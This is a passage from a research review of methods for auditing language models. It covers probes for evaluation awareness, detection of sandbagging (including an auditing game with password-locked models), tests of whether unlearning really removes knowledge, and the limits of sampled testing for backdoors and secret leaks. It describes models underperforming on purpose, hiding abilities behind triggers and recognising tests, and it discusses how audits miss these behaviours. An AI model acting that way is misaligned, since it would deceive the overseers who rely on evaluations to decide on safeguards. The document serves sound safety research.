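The standard probe responded almost entirely to the prompt's layout. If the four groups are equally common, it flags 49% of the tests and 47% of the user requests, so a "clean" result multiplies the odds that a prompt is a test by 0.96. For casual prompts, a clean result doesn't change the odds at all. This is a serious problem for auditors, who try to make their tests look like ordinary use, because the probe would return "clean" for every such test.

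Two further checks support this reading. When Devbunova had user messages rewritten in a formal academic tone without benchmark structure, the probe classified almost none of them as tests. DeepSeek-V3 had also sometimes filled in an "Answer:" field when rewriting. After Devbunova removed these entries, the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe flagged rose from 55–70% to 94–95%, although the requests had the same purpose in both versions. The failure was also nearly identical in every reported layer, from 8 to 31.

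The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the underlying concept, but the held-out prompts used to test it came from the same sources as its training data. All the casual tests came from MuTual and all the user requests from ShareGPT, so a probe could do well by recognising the sources. The MuTual prompts are the first lines of dialogues, without the questions that follow them in the benchmark, and they hardly look like tests. A probe that flags all of them as tests has probably learned to recognise MuTual's style.

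Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from two new sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, which are collections of harmful requests for testing safety. The results were very different, with neither probe classifying any of the prompts as a test. Both probes missed every case if prompts are labelled by their source, but they may have been right if prompts are labelled by whether Llama recognised a test.

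This ambiguity affects the whole experiment. A model that sees four lettered options might reasonably infer that someone is testing it, even if the question began as a user's request. A result counted as a false alarm in the table could then be a correct reading of the model's belief. Devbunova claims only that the standard method can't isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it. The evidence comes from linear probes on one 8-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't rule out a nonlinear signal.

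### A signal that survives rewriting

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, seem to contradict this. They studied 37 open models and report that a probe's AUROC stayed above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the model's answers below chance. They conclude that the rewrites disrupted the model's answers but not its internal signal.

That figure comes from one model, Gemma 2 9B Instruct, on the task of classifying texts as testing or deployment. The rewrites in the probe experiment added text around each item but left the item itself unchanged. One added instructions to answer in a fixed data format, and two others began by stating that the AI was being tested. The probe could therefore still use any difference in layout between test items and user items.

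The announcement also suggests a different reading of the result. Once the prompt said that a test was under way, Gemma reasonably labelled many more of the user items as tests, but the probe kept sorting the items by their original source. The probe may therefore have been tracking where a text came from rather than whether the model thinks it is being tested.

Nayan and colleagues also tested probes on Devbunova's four groups, which is a fairer comparison. They trained these probes on ten Gemma models, using a separate set of contrasting prompts. The AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75 at each model's best layer, and averaged 0.51 across all layers and models. Choosing the best of 25 or more layers after seeing the results inflates the best-layer scores, but they are still consistent with a modest signal that doesn't depend on layout.

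Layout also misled models when the researchers asked them directly to classify the prompts. The best of 32 runs on the four groups reached an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in Devbunova's study, scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts and 0.491 on the four groups.

So the two studies conflict much less than they appear to. The gap between 0.98 and about 0.7 seems to come more from how the researchers trained the probes than from the data or the models. On the testing-or-deployment task, probes trained on contrasting prompts averaged 0.73 at the best layer in the same ten Gemma models, compared with 0.70 on the four groups. A probe trained the same way in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.72 on the task. The probe that reached 0.98 was trained on labelled items from the task itself, so it could use any difference between the task's two collections of text, much as Devbunova's standard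 probe used layout. Nayan and colleagues don't report how that probe performs on the four groups.

Heidari and colleagues removed layout differences from the training data in another way. They trained their probe on 16 pairs of short prompts that differ only in a phrase, such as "You are talking to a real user" versus "You are talking to an ...". In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the probe separated MASK prompts from real user messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This is better evidence that the probe responds to the idea of evaluation, but the test prompts still differed from the user messages in topic, style and length.

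The probe's scores hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no higher than for a random direction. The correlations were low partly because the models rarely mentioned a test. The model that did so most often showed some sign of awareness in 6.1% of its answers, and even a probe that ranked all of those answers at the top would reach a correlation of only about 0.41. For the model that did so least often, the maximum is about 0.07.

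### Pushing the model along the probe's direction

If a probe has found something the model uses, changing the activations along the probe's direction should change the model's behavior. Researchers test this with steering, in which they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and compare the effect with that of adding a random vector of the same size.

Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers at once. Steering towards "evaluation" made the model call nearly everything a test, and its AUROC for telling tests from real use fell from 0.676 to 0.552. With a random direction, the AUROC was 0.685. Steering towards "evaluation" also raised the success rate of harmful HarmBench requests by 7.5 percentage points, while the random direction lowered it by 2.5. Steering at a single layer had almost no effect in three other models.

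They write that random directions reproduced none of these effects, but their detailed results are less clear-cut. When they pushed the other way, the learned direction lowered the AUROC to 0.601 and the random one to 0.608. The learned direction did make the model answer "test" less often, while the random one made it answer "test" more often. But an auditor couldn't treat the loss of discrimination alone as a sign that the direction carries awareness.

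In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, steering along an "evaluation" direction made three models write about tests more often. The average score for such writing rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the direction has some causal influence on the text. But a direction for the topic of evaluation would have the same effect, whether or not the model had been representing its own situation.

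### Larger models give different reasons

The signal might also depend on model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to decide whether a prompt came from a test and to explain their reasoning. A larger model then sorted the explanations by type. In the table below, the middle column covers explanations based on layout or artificial-looking details, such as a city called Exampleville. The last column covers those based on inferences about the prompt's purpose or recognition of a known benchmark.

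| Model | Layout or artificial details | Purpose or known benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.0% | 4.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5% | 16.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 32.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60.0% | 37.0% |

Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the verdict in the two Phi models. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in Phi-3 Medium, so the larger model seems to draw on more of the prompt.

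The trend is plausible, but the label "context" is too generous, because nearly half of the last column for Phi-3 Medium is recognition of a known benchmark, which depends on memory. The models were also told to point out "specific structural or semantic evidence", which encourages remarks about layout. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

The trend also doesn't fit well with Nayan and colleagues' results on the four groups. If larger models relied less on layout, they should do better once layout stops being informative, yet the best score there came from Gemma 3 1B. Singh and Chaudhary's study can't resolve this because its prompts don't separate layout from purpose. Their probes on Phi-3 Medium had AUROCs from 0.22 to 0.73, depending on the layer. The lowest value is further from chance than the highest, so an auditor who used that layer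 would have got the verdicts mostly backwards.

### A label for what the model noticed

All of these studies label a prompt by its source or by the model's answer when asked. Donnelly and colleagues instead built a model organism that labels each prompt itself. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep the sign and any talk of evaluation out of its reasoning. The sign in the final answer then indicates whether the model recognised a test.

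The researchers varied the system prompt to check that the sign meant what they intended. The first column below is for a prompt that only tells the model it belongs to the invented family, and the second is for one that also announces an evaluation.

| Prompts | Answers with the sign | With an evaluation announced |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Multiple-choice safety questions | 18.9% | 66.7% |
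| HarmBench harmful requests | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks for agents | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Real user messages | 14.8% | 62.1% |

The model treated almost every exam question as a test, but almost no HarmBench requests, which makes it more plausible that Devbunova's probes were right to return "clean" on HarmBench. Layout alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the model showed no sign of treating most multiple-choice safety questions as tests. But the label based on this sign also misses cases. The sign rarely appeared on agent tasks, even when the system prompt announced an evaluation, so its absence there is weak evidence that the model didn't take them for tests.

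Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They used ten linear probes, 22 readouts that translate activations into likely words, and a second model that answers questions about activations. None was consistently better than chance. They had built all of them on the original Qwen model so that none could simply learn the meaning of the sign. The extra training may have shifted the activations enough to stop some of the probes from working, as fine-tuning seems to have done to the Did-You-Lie probe. Even so, this was supposed to be an easy case, with conspicuous cues and a model that does not try to evade detection.

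### When the score falls

If a developer alters a model and its score on an evaluation-awareness probe then falls, the drop alone does not show that the model has become less aware of tests, and even a large drop does not show that the awareness is gone.

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) reduced how often models say they may be facing a test. They did this by changing the values of neurons, which in QwQ-32B are about 1.8 million numbers that the model's layers compute for each token. The researchers looked for neurons that take different values in sentences where the model says it may be facing a test, then fixed those neurons at their average value from other sentences. In the main experiments, which covered QwQ-32B and three versions of another model, fixing 5,000 neurons this way cut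 the share of answers with such remarks from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4%.

The model might still have recognised the tests without saying so, so the researchers also used a probe. They showed 280 texts to QwQ, each once with the answer "testing" and once with "deployment", and used the average difference in activations between the two as the probe's direction. On 120 held-out texts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.814, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.08 either way for a sample of that size. Its balanced accuracy at the best threshold was 0.767. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the layer and the threshold on the same 120 texts.

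They then replayed 262 text segments in which the model had mentioned a test, with and without the intervention. The text was identical in both runs, so a lower score couldn't come from the model no longer mentioning a test. They did the same with the prompts alone, before any reasoning. As a control, they held random neurons from the same layers fixed.

| Fall in probe score | 30,000 selected neurons | 30,000 random neurons |
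|---|---|---|
| Segments that mention a test | 4.09 | 0.48 |
| Prompts before any reasoning | 1.98 | 1.07 |

Feng and colleagues state that reading the fall as reduced awareness assumes that the probe correctly captures unspoken evaluation awareness and that the model represents that awareness linearly.

A small example shows what happens if the first assumption fails. Let a be how strongly the model represents that it faces a test, let b be how ready it is to write the word "test", and let the probe's score be 0.6a + 0.8b. If a and b are both 5, the score is 7. An intervention that sets b to zero lowers the score by 57%, to 3, without changing a.

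Something like this could have happened in QwQ. Feng and colleagues examined 20 selected neurons individually, and for nine of them, most of the ten words the neuron promoted most were related to testing. The probe's direction comes from the model's activations on the answers "testing" and "deployment", and the probe reads the input to the last layer, where activations probably have a lot to do with the next word. Scores on the prompts are a better check because the model hasn't written anything yet, but switching off random neurons lowered those scores 54% as much as switching off the selected ones. If a lower score meant less awareness, switching off random neurons would also have removed about half as much awareness.

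The second assumption matters even if the probe's direction is correct. A linear probe's score can fall to chance while a nonlinear classifier can still detect the trait, as with the facial attributes that LEACE erased.

A change in behaviour doesn't confirm that evaluation awareness was removed either. With 30,000 neurons held fixed, QwQ refused 46.4% of harmful requests instead of 56.5%, even on questions where it had not mentioned a test in either condition. Reduced awareness explains only part of the overall drop in refusals at most, because about half of it disappeared when Feng and colleagues preserved the part of the neurons' output that directly promotes refusal. They attribute at most 39% to 47% of the drop to unspoken awareness and other internal changes combined. Nayan and colleagues found the opposite relationship in Llama, which complied with more harmful requests when pushed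 towards "evaluation".

Singh and Chaudhary also infer too much from a changed answer. They rewrote 200 prompts to look like real use and steered the models away from "evaluation", after which about 71% of the verdicts switched from "evaluation" to "deployment". They describe this as neutralising evaluation awareness. But the rewriting alone switched 48% of the verdicts, and a model that labels a rewritten prompt "deployment" may simply have been misled by the rewriting.

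Feng and colleagues kept their probe's direction fixed, which makes the scores comparable but favours the conclusion that the signal is gone. Training a fresh probe on the altered activations, as researchers do in concept erasure, would be more informative, provided that its training data separate layout from purpose.

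## Telling a missing ability from a hidden one

A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test could fail it on purpose. If the model answers a question about viruses wrongly, it may never have learned the right answer, or it may be withholding it. Its developer may also have removed the knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. The wrong answer can look the same in all three cases.

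The difference matters because developers use these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. A model that can't help make a weapon may need few safeguards, but one that is sandbagging might help a user who finds the right prompt. Unlearning creates a similar problem if it only stops the model from giving the answers, because anyone who can download the weights may be able to recover them.

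### Five models and a blind audit

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well auditors can tell a sandbagging model from an honest one. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. The tasks covered general reasoning, programming, difficult science questions, tic-tac-toe, and hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden string.

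The red team made both sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, from Llama 3.3 70B. Each imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on certain tasks unless its prompt contained a password. To show that the ability was still there, the red team had to raise the model's score by at least ten percentage points on at least one task by using the password. The other three models were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. The third, Yew, was Llama 3.1 8B padded to look like a larger model.

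The blue team had the models' weights, their test transcripts and an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B for comparison. It didn't know how the red team had made the models. In the first phase, it spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. A verdict counted as correct if the team gave a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or an honest model at most 50%.

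| Model | What it really was | Probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, padded copy of the small model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one of the five models right in the first phase and two in the second. Coin flips would get two or fewer right half the time, so five models are too few to show that the methods are worse than guessing. As Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, the probabilities are probably also exaggerated because the rules rewarded confident verdicts.

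Still, Cedar was the only model that the blue team cleared in the first phase, and the only one it said should be deployed. Even the correct verdict on Oak was partly luck. The team gave its highest probability, 92%, to Oak sandbagging on general reasoning, which it was not doing. It gave 75% to the hacking puzzles, where Oak was sandbagging.

### Which methods worked

| Method | Cedar | Oak | Honest models |
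|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed | Some suspicion | False alarms on Baobab and Yew |
| Trying other prompts | Missed | 8-point gain on hacking puzzles | Similar gains from many prompts |
| Deception probe | Clearly raised scores | No usable signal | False alarms on Baobab and Maple |
| Training on one example of the same task | Caught | 35-point gain, but only in a test after the game | False alarm on Baobab |
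| Training on a different task | Large gains | Missed | Reference model gained too |
| Training not to refuse requests | Missed | Missed | No gains |

Cedar's mistakes resembled those of a real weaker model, and an auditor could not detect a perfect imitation from the answers alone. An automated transcript reader treated Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as a sign that it was trying to look neither weak nor strong. The team suspected Yew because they expected a larger model to do better than the reference, but Yew and the reference were the same model.

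Most verdicts in the first phase came from trying prompts and looking for surprising improvements. Cedar improved less than Yew and the reference model did. Honest models also improved with prompts unrelated to the task, and each model responded to different prompts, so the reference model was a poor guide to what was normal.

The deception probe, a version of the instruction-pair probe, was right about Cedar on many tasks, but the blue team didn't trust it enough to act on the result. The probe responded to Baobab's double negatives, and Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. With Oak, the team checked the probe by instructing the model to sandbag. The scores didn't rise, so the team rightly ignored them. An auditor who skips this check could mistake a broken probe's low scores for evidence that the model isn't sandbagging.

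In an earlier practice game with simpler models, a blue team using only transcripts and prompts caught one of two sandbaggers and became moderately suspicious of the other. It raised no false alarms on three honest models, which the red team had not modified. So the false-alarm rate of these methods seems to depend heavily on how strange the honest models are.

### Why training helps honest models too

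In the second phase, the blue team repeatedly trained the model on a single correct solution, written by a stronger model, to a problem it found difficult. One solution can hardly teach a whole subject, so a large improvement on the other problems suggests that the model already had the ability. Cedar improved on every task where the team tried this, and it improved more where it had been hiding more of its ability.

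The team ran out of time before it could do the same for Oak on the hacking puzzles. It trained Oak on general reasoning and programming, but neither improved its hacking score. Oak was sandbagging on only one kind of task, and removing the sandbagging required an example of that task. When Taylor and colleagues later ran the missing experiment, Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 points.

The password raises Oak's score by only 13 points, so at least 22 of the 35 points must come from something other than the ability the password unlocks. An honest model could gain from the same source.

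A model's score can rise for several reasons. An honest model often performs below its best, for instance because it doesn't use the tools or format its answer as the test requires, and a good example can correct this. The example may also contain the solution. The tic-tac-toe opponent always gave the same reply to the same moves, so a model could win every game by copying the example, and most models rose to nearly 100%. Finally, the blue team kept the training stage with the highest score, which favours lucky results.

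Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and the reference model gained ten on part of the reasoning test. These false gains are close to Oak's true gap of 13 points, so a threshold low enough to catch slight sandbagging would also flag honest models.

Random noise can't teach a model anything, so Taylor and colleagues later tried adding it to the weights, hoping to disrupt whatever held the score down. They divided the best score at any noise level by the normal score. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it wasn't. If the scores follow bell curves, these averages and the reported spreads correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.66. Taking the best of several noisy scores also tends to push the ratio above 1 for an honest model.

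Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train the model on examples of the task whether or not they suspect sandbagging, and then measure what it can do. This changes the purpose of the test from detecting a hidden ability to estimating how dangerous the model could become if someone trained it. An honest model's improvement is a false alarm for an auditor looking for hidden abilities, but it belongs in the developer's estimate.

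I think this is the right advice where good examples exist, but there may be none to train on for open-ended work such as research. The result also comes from two sandbaggers made from the same base model. Both had learned a fixed habit of underperforming, which training may remove more easily than a strategy. A model with a strategy might do well whenever it detects signs of training and keep sandbagging otherwise.

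### Which answer does the model recognise?

The Probe of Internal Recognition tests for a hidden answer without asking the model to do its best. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto adapts it from the Concealed Information Test, a forensic method dating to Lykken's work in 1959. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime, such as the weapon, among plausible alternatives and measures the suspect's physical responses to each. A guilty suspect may respond more strongly to the true detail, while an innocent one has no reason to.

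The probe treats the options in a multiple-choice question the same way. It records the activations at the last token of each option, usually in a middle layer. On questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, it then calculates

w = average of (activations for the correct option − mean activations for the wrong options)

For a new question, a linear probe with weights w scores each option. The option with the highest score is the one the model recognises. Since all the options belong to the same question, the probe can't succeed just by detecting the question's topic or format. On Gemma 2 9B, ten known questions were enough to pick the correct option 82% of the time.

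The table shows how often the probe picked the correct option when the model gave a wrong answer to a question it knew, or after unlearning. The last column shows the same rate for questions the model didn't know. Guessing among the four options would be correct 25% of the time.

| Model | Correct option recognised | On unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models, told to deceive | 70–87% | 28–40% |
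| Gemma 2, trained to sandbag | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma 2, trained to imitate a weaker model | 63% | 34% |
| Gemma 2, password-locked by other researchers | 93% | about 30% |
| Gemma 2, after unlearning | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after unlearning (two methods) | 36% and 38% | 35% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 85% to 93% for hidden answers, which leaves out the 63% for the sandbagger most like Cedar (margin of error 52% to 74%). The probe still does much better than guessing on that sandbagger, but it misses more than a third of the hidden answers.

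Dingeto tested whether the model uses this signal by adding the direction w to the activations of a wrong option. Gemma then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

An auditor wouldn't know the correct answers that a model was hiding, so a second detector compares the option the model recognises as correct with the one it gives. A large difference in score suggests the model is hiding something. The detector's AUROC for telling hidden answers from unknown ones was 0.718 on the model that Dingeto trained to sandbag and 0.892 on the password-locked one. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, then at a 5% false-alarm rate the detector catches about 20% of hidden answers on the first model and 54% on the second.

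Reading activations wasn't always necessary. The password-locked model gave its wrong answers with low confidence, and a detector that used only its outputs scored 0.845. Combining this detector with the one that read activations raised the score to 0.929. Activations matter more when a model is confident in its false answers. In a separate test, the AUROC of a detector that used only outputs fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the model's false answers became more confident, while the AUROC of one that read activations stayed near 0.95.

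### Hiding and erasure

Dingeto proposes the probe as a check on unlearning because of the results in the last two rows of the table. The probe could usually still find an answer that a model was hiding, but after unlearning, recognition fell to about the level for questions the model had never known. When Dingeto removed only knowledge about cybersecurity, recognition in that subject fell to 34%. It also fell in biology and chemistry, but only to 68% and 51%. The separation was less clear on another model, Zephyr, where recognition after unlearning was still 46% or 51%, depending on the unlearning method.

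The paper calls an ability hidden if a prompt, password or other trigger can bring it back without changing the weights. If none can, the paper counts the ability as erased, even if a little more training might restore it. A developer who publishes the weights would need a stricter definition of "erased".

The unlearning method RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) shows why. It trains the model to push its activations towards a random direction whenever the forbidden topic comes up. A probe that reads those activations may find nothing even if the weights still hold much of what the model needs to answer. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes the same problem with a tool that translates activations into words. The tool fails to find knowledge after unlearning has altered the representations, but fine-tuning can often restore accuracy to nearly its original level.

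Dingeto states several limits. The probe can't tell erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, because it gives no signal in either case. It also needs a list of candidate answers, which it can build from the model's own attempts at a factual question but not for open-ended reasoning. The detector that flags hiding also needs an earlier checkpoint of the same model, which an outside auditor may not have. If the model had already begun to sandbag at that checkpoint, the checkpoint would mislead the auditor about what the model knew.

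The probe also fails once someone trains a model to defeat it. In Dingeto's own attempt, the probe's recognition of hidden answers fell to 34%, compared with 31% on questions the model couldn't answer. The model could still answer 71% of the questions when given its trigger. A more powerful, nonlinear probe did no better.

### Bringing the knowledge back

A relearning test briefly fine-tunes an unlearned model and checks whether the knowledge returns, which it often does. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that fine-tuning could reliably reverse the best unlearning methods within 16 training steps, and sometimes in one, using at most 128 examples.

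Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that two models can give nearly the same outputs but differ in how fast they learn a skill. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean for up to 500 steps, the model that had once known Korean learned it much faster. They found the same pattern with multiplication and division.

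As a further check, the experiment included a model with random initial weights, trained to imitate the oracle. This model relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The difference therefore came from what remained in the bilingual model's weights, not from the behaviour it had been trained to show. These language models had only 100 million parameters, but the experiment included a model that never had the knowledge, which is the control a relearning test needs.

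Such a control is expensive for larger models because it has to be trained from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Earlier safeguards, added after training, typically fail within a few hundred steps.

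Relearning tests therefore provide evidence that models like the ones Dingeto's probe classifies as erased still have some of the knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested RMU too, and their models relearned quickly. The two studies used different models, so they don't compare the tests directly. But their results don't conflict, because a model can be unable to use its knowledge and still keep enough of it to recover quickly.

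### New learning can look like recovery

Like the training in the auditing game, a relearning test can raise false alarms, because fine-tuning a model on a list of facts will improve its answers about them even if it never knew them. *BLADE* (2026) reports an unlearning method with a combined score of 0.970 for forgetting and remaining quality, compared with 0.828 for the next best. Its performance still declined after one pass of training on the forgotten material, but some of that decline could reflect new learning.

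Comparing how quickly a model recovers the material with how quickly a model retrained without it learns it can help tell a missing ability from a hidden one. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with the proposed method recovered the material more slowly than those treated with three older methods, but were less resistant to recovery than a fully retrained model. Without the retrained model, the result would have shown only that some methods were better than others.

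It also helps to ask the model about facts that were neither in the fine-tuning data nor deducible from it. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes studies in which training on some facts brought back other, independent ones, which new learning can't easily explain. The survey also warns that a different kind of attack, which searches directly for inputs that make the model produce a given text, can extract text the model has never seen. Success with that attack therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden knowledge.

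Models can rank differently depending on whether researchers report the gain from relearning or the final score. If one model scores 30% after unlearning and 60% after relearning, while another goes from 50% to 65%, the first has the larger gain but the second has the higher final score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore measures recovered knowledge by accuracy on new questions after relearning, and compares methods from nearly equal starting scores.

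*DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) notes that even its retrained control model can recognise some deleted items, either from its earlier general training or by inference from the retained data. Recognising them is not evidence that the model trained on the deleted data. The right control depends on what the developer promises to remove. It should be a model trained without the records if the promise is to remove one person's records, or a model that never acquired the ability if the promise is to remove an ability.

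### When a model fails to relearn

A failed relearning attempt can mean that the knowledge is gone, or just that the attempt was too weak. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applies the usual standard, which counts unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one retrained without the material. It reports that unlearned models tend to recover the material even from harmless data that doesn't contain it. In *Beyond Forgetting*, however, a small number of forgotten or related examples restored the knowledge fully, while unrelated examples did not. An auditor who had tried only the unrelated examples would have reported a clean result on the same models. Training on biology also restored knowledge about cybersecurity.

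*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) gives a more encouraging example. The researchers made a model forget facts from five topics, retrained it on two of them and tested it on the other three. The model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 retraining steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. When they retrained it on just two questions, it answered none of 18 others correctly. That result is still compatible with a recovery rate of up to about 15%, at 95% confidence, and it applies only to that way of retraining.

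A model may also fail to relearn because unlearning has damaged it. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared 12 unlearning methods by how much they changed the model's sensitivity to small adjustments to its weights. They class a method as globally destructive if that sensitivity changes about as much for general text as for the material to be forgotten. A model damaged in this way might struggle to learn anything, so an auditor should check that it can still learn an unrelated subject at a normal speed.

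The auditor also needs a positive control, a model known to contain the same knowledge in hidden form, to show that the procedure can recover it. If that model recovers quickly and the unlearned one learns no faster than a model that was never taught the material, the test supports a relative certificate that, for the kinds of data, training settings and number of steps tested, the unlearned model gives an attacker no measurable head start. A better attack might still recover the knowledge, and the model might still be able to learn the material from scratch.

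A model can still use information missing from its weights if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. A second safeguard helped prevent this, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

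## Backdoors and leaks that sampled tests miss

The sandbagging models in the auditing game showed their full ability only when a prompt contained a password. This property is trigger-dependent, meaning that a model shows it only on a small set of inputs, called triggers. Backdoors are also trigger-dependent. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a harmless backdoor in which a fixed phrase makes a language model continue an English text in French or German.

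A tester who samples prompts at random will find a backdoor only if the sample happens to contain its trigger. An attacker can make this very unlikely. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates only when one trigger appears in the system prompt and another in the user's message. If each trigger independently appears in one in 10,000 inputs, both appear in one in 100 million.

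Triggers can also arise without an attacker. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives where it snows all the time.

### Sampling 256 of 4,096 prompts

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether any of 4,096 prompts makes a model reveal a secret, and tries 256 of them at random. If exactly one prompt leaks, the auditor misses it 93.75% of the time, because the sample covers only a sixteenth of the prompts. If w prompts leak, the chance of missing all of them is roughly (15/16)^w. The exact figures are:

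| Leaking prompts among 4,096 | Chance that 256 random tests miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93.75% |
| 7 | 64% |
| 16 | 36% |
| 46 | 5% |

The last row gives the 95% confidence bound. After 256 clean results, up to 46 of the 4,096 prompts could still leak. This figure comes from the rule of three, with a small correction for the limited number of prompts. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor would have to try 3,892 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

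Feng and Stiller measured how much this matters for real models. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, to memorise invented 16-character secrets and then to refuse requests for them. They used several levels of refusal training, which gave them 48 pairs of a secret and a trained model. For each pair, they built 4,096 prompts by combining eight options for each of four features, such as the role the user claims to have and the form of the request. They ran every prompt, so they knew which ones made the model leak the secret.

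In 30 of the 48 pairs, at least one prompt revealed the secret. On average, a random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak in about 12 of these 30 pairs (41.06%). Most of these misses would come from 13 pairs in which at most seven prompts revealed the secret.

Choosing prompts more cleverly did not help detect models that leak rarely. Feng and Stiller tried a method that favours prompts sharing features with those that have already leaked. It typically found 27.55% of the leaking prompts, compared with 6.25% for random sampling, but it still missed 43.33% of the leaking pairs. The method cannot learn from leaks until it finds the first one, and by then the auditor already knows that the model leaks. The number of leaks a search finds is therefore a poor guide to how often it misses a model that leaks rarely.

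### When every prompt has been tried

Trying all 4,096 prompts removes the sampling error, but the verdict can still depend on how the auditor runs them. Feng and Stiller ran the full set once in batches of eight and once with each prompt on its own. The model always chose its most likely next token, so there was no deliberate randomness. Of the 2,658 cases in which a prompt leaked in at least one run, 342 leaked in only one. Batching probably changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic, which can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. When they repeated the single-prompt run in the same order, they got the same outputs.

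Most pairs had several leaking prompts, so the disagreement changed only one verdict. For that pair, one prompt leaked in the batched run and none did in the single-prompt run. A separate search that wasn't limited to the fixed set of prompts also extracted this secret. The single-prompt run correctly showed no leaks for those 4,096 prompts under those conditions, but it would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether the model could reveal the secret at all.

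### Checking a leak and certifying that there is none

Anyone can check a reported leak by rerunning the model on the same prompt, but to certify that a model doesn't leak, an auditor has to account for every prompt in the declared set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, so trying them all is impossible.

Feng and Stiller prove that deciding whether a leaking prompt exists is NP-complete in general. A proposed leaking prompt can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Certifying that no prompt leaks is co-NP-complete. Unless a widely doubted conjecture is true, some leak-free models have no short, quickly checkable proof that they are leak-free.

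If the model samples its words partly at random, a certificate might instead guarantee that no prompt causes a leak with probability above, say, 1%. This is even harder in general, because the auditor has to work out how many of the random choices produce a leak for each prompt.

These results hold even if the auditor has a complete description of the model. But they concern the worst case, and the proofs use artificial models that leak exactly when the prompt solves a logic puzzle, so they don't show that a typical trained model is hard to certify.

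Some simple models can be certified efficiently. Feng and Stiller give an algorithm for a model that processes short windows of neighbouring tokens, then combines the results once across the whole prompt, using a single attention head (a component that takes a weighted average over tokens). The model must also choose between two outputs without randomness. The algorithm finds the worst prompt by working through the windows in order instead of trying every prompt. Certification becomes co-NP-complete again when the model has two layers that each combine information across the whole prompt, and modern language models have dozens of layers.

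A developer can also pass the model's answers through a trusted filter that replaces every leaking answer with a safe one. This guarantees that no prompt can extract the secret, however complicated the model is, but the guarantee covers only the forms of the secret that the filter recognises.

### How far a black-box estimate can be off

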